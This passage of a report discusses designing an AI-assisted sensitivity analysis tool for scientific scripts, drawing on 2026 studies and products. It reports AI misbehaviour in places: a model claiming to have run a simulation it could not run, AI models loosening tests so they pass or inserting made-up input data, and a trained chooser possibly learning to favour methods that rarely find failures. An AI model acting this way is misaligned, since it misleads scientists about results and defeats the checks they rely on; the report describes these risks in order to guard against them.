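A skill file is advice to a language model, though, which can skip a step or apply it badly. Skill files suit the parts of the design that need judgement, such as proposing alternatives. The plan file, the reruns and the log need ordinary software that works the same way every time.

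### Agents that choose the method

*Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that learns which sensitivity method to use. The system summarizes each problem in a few numbers, such as the number of inputs and outputs and the number of runs allowed. One agent picks a method, another writes the code, and the system runs it and scores the quality of the result. The score makes the system more or less likely to pick that method for similar problems. The system also keeps an archive of earlier sessions, so it starts a familiar problem with what worked before.

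Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues worry mainly that the code may not carry out the method the system picked. If an agent picks Sobol indices and the code does something else, the system learns from the result as if Sobol indices had produced it. They therefore make the agents pass each other structured forms instead of free text, and they add checkpoints between agents to measure how similar the plan and the implementation are in meaning. They report that learning got worse without such checks.

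A tool for ordinary scripts can avoid most of this problem by calling tested library functions for Morris screening and Sobol indices. Training a model to choose the method could still help with unusual programs, but its training score would have to ignore whether the conclusion held. Otherwise the model might learn to prefer methods that rarely find a failure.

### Keeping the numbers out of the model's hands

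The system for structural reliability that Jeon and colleagues built in 2026 gives some evidence for using a fixed script. They tested it on 20 problems that asked for a probability of failure, and compared it with the same language model answering directly. The system had a median error of 3.8%, and its error exceeded 20% on five problems. The direct answers had a median error of 76.6%, and their error exceeded 20% on 13 problems. One direct answer included the words "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although the model could not run anything.

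The comparison slightly favors the system. The model was a fairly small open one with reasoning turned off and no access to code, whereas a leading assistant in late 2026 would write and run a program. The reference solutions also used the same random seed as the system, which may have made some answers agree more closely. The result still supports taking every reported number from a recorded run.

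A computed number can be wrong even when the code runs correctly. In one bridge girder problem, the planning agent chose a fast approximation that didn't suit the shape of the failure boundary, and the code gave a failure probability of 0.12% when the right answer was about 2.3%.

The system stops to ask the user at up to four points: when information is missing, when it has chosen a type of method, when it needs a specific advanced method, and when a more accurate calculation is available. These stops help only if the user knows enough to answer well. An engineer who didn't know the approximation's weakness would probably have approved it for the girder. A sensitivity analysis tool should therefore ask scientists about what they know, such as which smoothing windows are plausible, and choose the sampling method itself.

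### What do the main science assistants offer?

By September 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all selling products for scientists, according to *No. 024*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). Claude Science, Rosalind Workbench and Phylo's Biomni can all run analyses. As far as their makers' descriptions show, none of the three varies a script's parameters by default to see whether the conclusion still holds.

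| Assistant | Built-in check | What the check leaves to the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Science (Anthropic) | A reviewer compares the assistant's claims with the record of what ran | Rerunning the analysis, and judging whether the method suits the question |
| Biomni (Phylo) | A second agent critiques a finished answer, on request | Confirming parameters and statistical assumptions |
| Rosalind Workbench (OpenAI) | The user approves the analysis plan and inspects the outputs | Deciding which settings to question |

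Claude Science, which Anthropic launched on 30 June, comes closest. It writes and runs code, and Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) says that every output carries a history of how it was made. After a response, a reviewer looks for problems such as results that no code produced or values that contradict their source file. This review is on by default except on the cheapest plan that includes the app. Anthropic's *The reviewer* says that the reviewer does not rerun analyses or judge whether the method suits the research question. A window of twice the intended length would pass the review if the assistant reported it accurately.

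Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that early testers had asked for a "replication" button that would make the assistant check its own output sceptically. One of them, the neuroscientist Stephen Francis, said it noticeably improved accuracy. Despite its name, the button seems to do the same job as the reviewer rather than repeat the analysis with other settings.

Biomni's reviewer looks for a wider range of problems, including missing limitations and conclusions the evidence does not support. Automatic review is an experimental setting that the user has to turn on. Phylo's *Ask a second agent to critique a completed Biomni response* suggests asking afterwards which of the reviewer's findings change the conclusion and which affect only the presentation. That is nearly the right question, but the reviewer would answer it by reading the analysis, not rerunning it.

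OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes an analysis of sequencing data in Rosalind Workbench, where the scientist checks the inputs, approves a plan and then inspects quality measures and saved files. The approval step would be a natural place to show the alternatives.

Most of the necessary parts are therefore in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science*, the app can also send long jobs to a laboratory's own computing cluster, which would make the sixteen-processor budget realistic. A user can already add instructions to its reviewer, for example to list every setting the request did not specify. The assistants still lack a plan fixed in advance and a script that carries it out without the user having to ask.

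### Do people notice choices when they see them?

Listing the parameters helps only if people can judge the list. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* by giving ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television maker's sales data. A language model had written the code and explained it in plain English, and Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations where necessary. Participants saw only the explanations. A note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who found the most problems earned a bonus.

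They still missed serious flaws, including some that needed no technical knowledge to spot. The AI had looked for the best marketing plan while keeping every factor, such as advertising spending, within its past range. None of the ten questioned this limit, although spending more than before is an obvious option. Most also failed to notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, which anyone in marketing knows about. They were better at spotting errors in what the AI had done than at noticing steps it had left out.

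Virk and Liu then tried two remedies with 18 new participants. Everyone saw explanations divided into clear numbered steps, and for half of the tasks each step also listed two alternatives, such as another type of model. The effects were mixed:

- In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten original participants noticed. With numbered steps, eight of nine did, but with numbered steps and alternatives only four of nine did.
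- Participants found more problems with the steps alone in three tasks, where the alternatives were technical and the real flaws were simple.
- They found the most problems with the alternatives in four other tasks, by a large margin. But these problems had little to do with the alternatives, which may just have made people think harder.

With groups of nine, even the gap between eight and four could easily be chance. By an exact test, a gap at least that large would appear about 13% of the time if the alternatives made no difference. Only some participants recognised a better alternative when they saw one, and neither experience nor time spent explained which ones did.

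Several participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. This is probably the most useful finding for a sensitivity analysis tool, because reruns can supply both. For example, the tool could report that "with the median, the patients have two fewer bursts per minute than the volunteers" instead of explaining that "the median is less affected by extreme values", which leaves the reader to work out how the choice changes the result. Virk and Liu didn't test reruns, and scientists know more about methods than these participants did, so the idea still needs testing.

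In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) found a case where a rerun would have been very informative. They watched 20 people with no training in data analysis make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them asked about trends in film budgets and takings and received almost identical line charts with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films in one chart and added them up in the other. It often made such decisions without mentioning them. Participants tried to check the data or the calculations only three times in 60 sessions, although several said they didn't fully trust the results.

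These studies suggest that the display should be a short list, with each decision on its own line and the result of the alternative beside it. The list should include steps that the script leaves out, such as adjusting for age, since people are unlikely to notice their absence.

### Can the tool help someone find a pleasing result?

A tool that reruns a study in hundreds of ways also shows which way gives the most favorable result. If 20 independent analyses of data with no real effect each have a 5% chance of a significant result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Analyses of the same data give correlated results, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

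The burst example shows a subtler version of the problem. In the grid, a 50-millisecond window raises Y from 2 to 8. A researcher could make that window the baseline and remove it from the list of parameters. The reported difference would be four times as large, and the conclusion would hold for every remaining combination of threshold and merge gap. The researcher could then truthfully report that the result had passed a sensitivity analysis.

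The most important safeguard against this is to fix the grid and the baseline before anyone sees the results, as Gao and Xiao's procedure does. The tool can store a dated copy of the plan with an outside service. If the researcher later changes the baseline, the report should show results for both baselines.

The tool can also hide the outcome, Y, while the researcher chooses settings. The researcher still needs some output to tell whether a setting works, so the tool could randomly shuffle the labels "patient" and "volunteer" and show everyone's burst counts together. The researcher could then reject a threshold that gives an absurd number of bursts without learning whether it helps the conclusion.

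The assistant should log every run, including trial runs and runs that crashed, and give the total in the final report, so that readers can see whether the published analysis was the only one or one of many.

Bridgeford and colleagues warn that AI models often change a test so that it passes instead of fixing the code, and sometimes insert made-up input data. An assistant told to remove the warnings might therefore loosen the test, narrow a range or delete an alternative. The tool should give the assistant read-only access to the plan, the test and the original data.

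These safeguards mostly protect honest researchers from drifting towards the answer they hoped for. They don't stop someone determined to cheat, who can copy the script and run it elsewhere, or start a new project after seeing the results. Scientists will also often have seen Y long before starting the tool. The plan should then state that it was written after the result, so that readers know to trust it less.

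A critic, or a company that dislikes a finding, could also misuse the check by running thousands of alternatives and publicising the few that make the finding disappear. A critic's grid therefore also needs a date, a full log and a reason for each alternative.

### Will anyone read the flags?

If most warnings are false, as they were among those the expert checked in the cancer study, scientists will stop reading them. Suppose two of the 12 parameters can overturn the conclusion, and the tool flags both of them along with 30% of the other ten. Three of its five flags would be false. If it flagged only 10% of the other ten, one of its three flags would be false.

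More computing wouldn't bring the 30% down, because most of these false alarms come from alternatives that an expert wouldn't defend. Whether the flags are believable therefore depends on the scientist approving the alternatives, which is also the step a busy person is most likely to click through. Asking for a decision on each alternative the assistant proposed, without an "approve all" button, would make clicking through slightly harder.

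The way the tool presents the flags also matters:

- It can combine related flags. In the burst example, the editor should show one warning that names both the threshold and the merge gap, not a separate warning on each.
- It can put a single change that overturns the conclusion above a combination of three or four changes.
- It can let the scientist dismiss a flag with a short reason, and bring it back only if that part of the code changes. Over time, a laboratory's saved reasons would become the kind of field knowledge that O'Brien thought such a tool would need.
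- It can run the full check only when a result is about to leave the laboratory, for example in a draft paper, and not after every edit.

People may also accept a flag too readily. Of the 20 participants Lee and colleagues observed, 12 copied a suggestion from ChatGPT at least once, and three followed inappropriate ones. A flag should therefore not include a button that switches the script to the alternative value. It is meant to make the scientist justify a setting, and the original setting may well be better.

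### What about the parameters without a flag?

A scientist who sees two highlighted lines may assume all the others are safe. Lee and colleagues found that several participants trusted charts because they looked clear, even when the charts had flaws they didn't notice. A tidy display of test results could easily have the same effect.

The editor can reduce this risk by separating parameters that passed from untested ones. Next to a parameter that passed, it could show "conclusion held from 50 to 100 milliseconds", so the reader can see that 200 milliseconds was not tested. Parameters outside the plan should have their own mark, and the editor should never show a tick or a score for the whole script. Editing a line should clear the results that depend on it. Phylo advises Biomni's users to "treat the review as a critique, not a certification", and that advice would suit this tool too.

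A parameter that passed may still matter in a rare combination. Suppose the conclusion fails only when six particular parameters all take their alternative values. If each has two values, a Morris trajectory passes through seven of their 64 combinations, so it has an 11% chance of finding the failure. Ten trajectories would miss it 31% of the time. A thousand random draws would find it about 16 times, which is another reason to run them overnight for any result that matters.

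More runs can't reveal a parameter that both models and the scientist left out of the plan. A colleague who reads the plan, which is much shorter than the code, before the runs start might see what is missing. Even someone who can't program could notice that the plan leaves out the patients' age.
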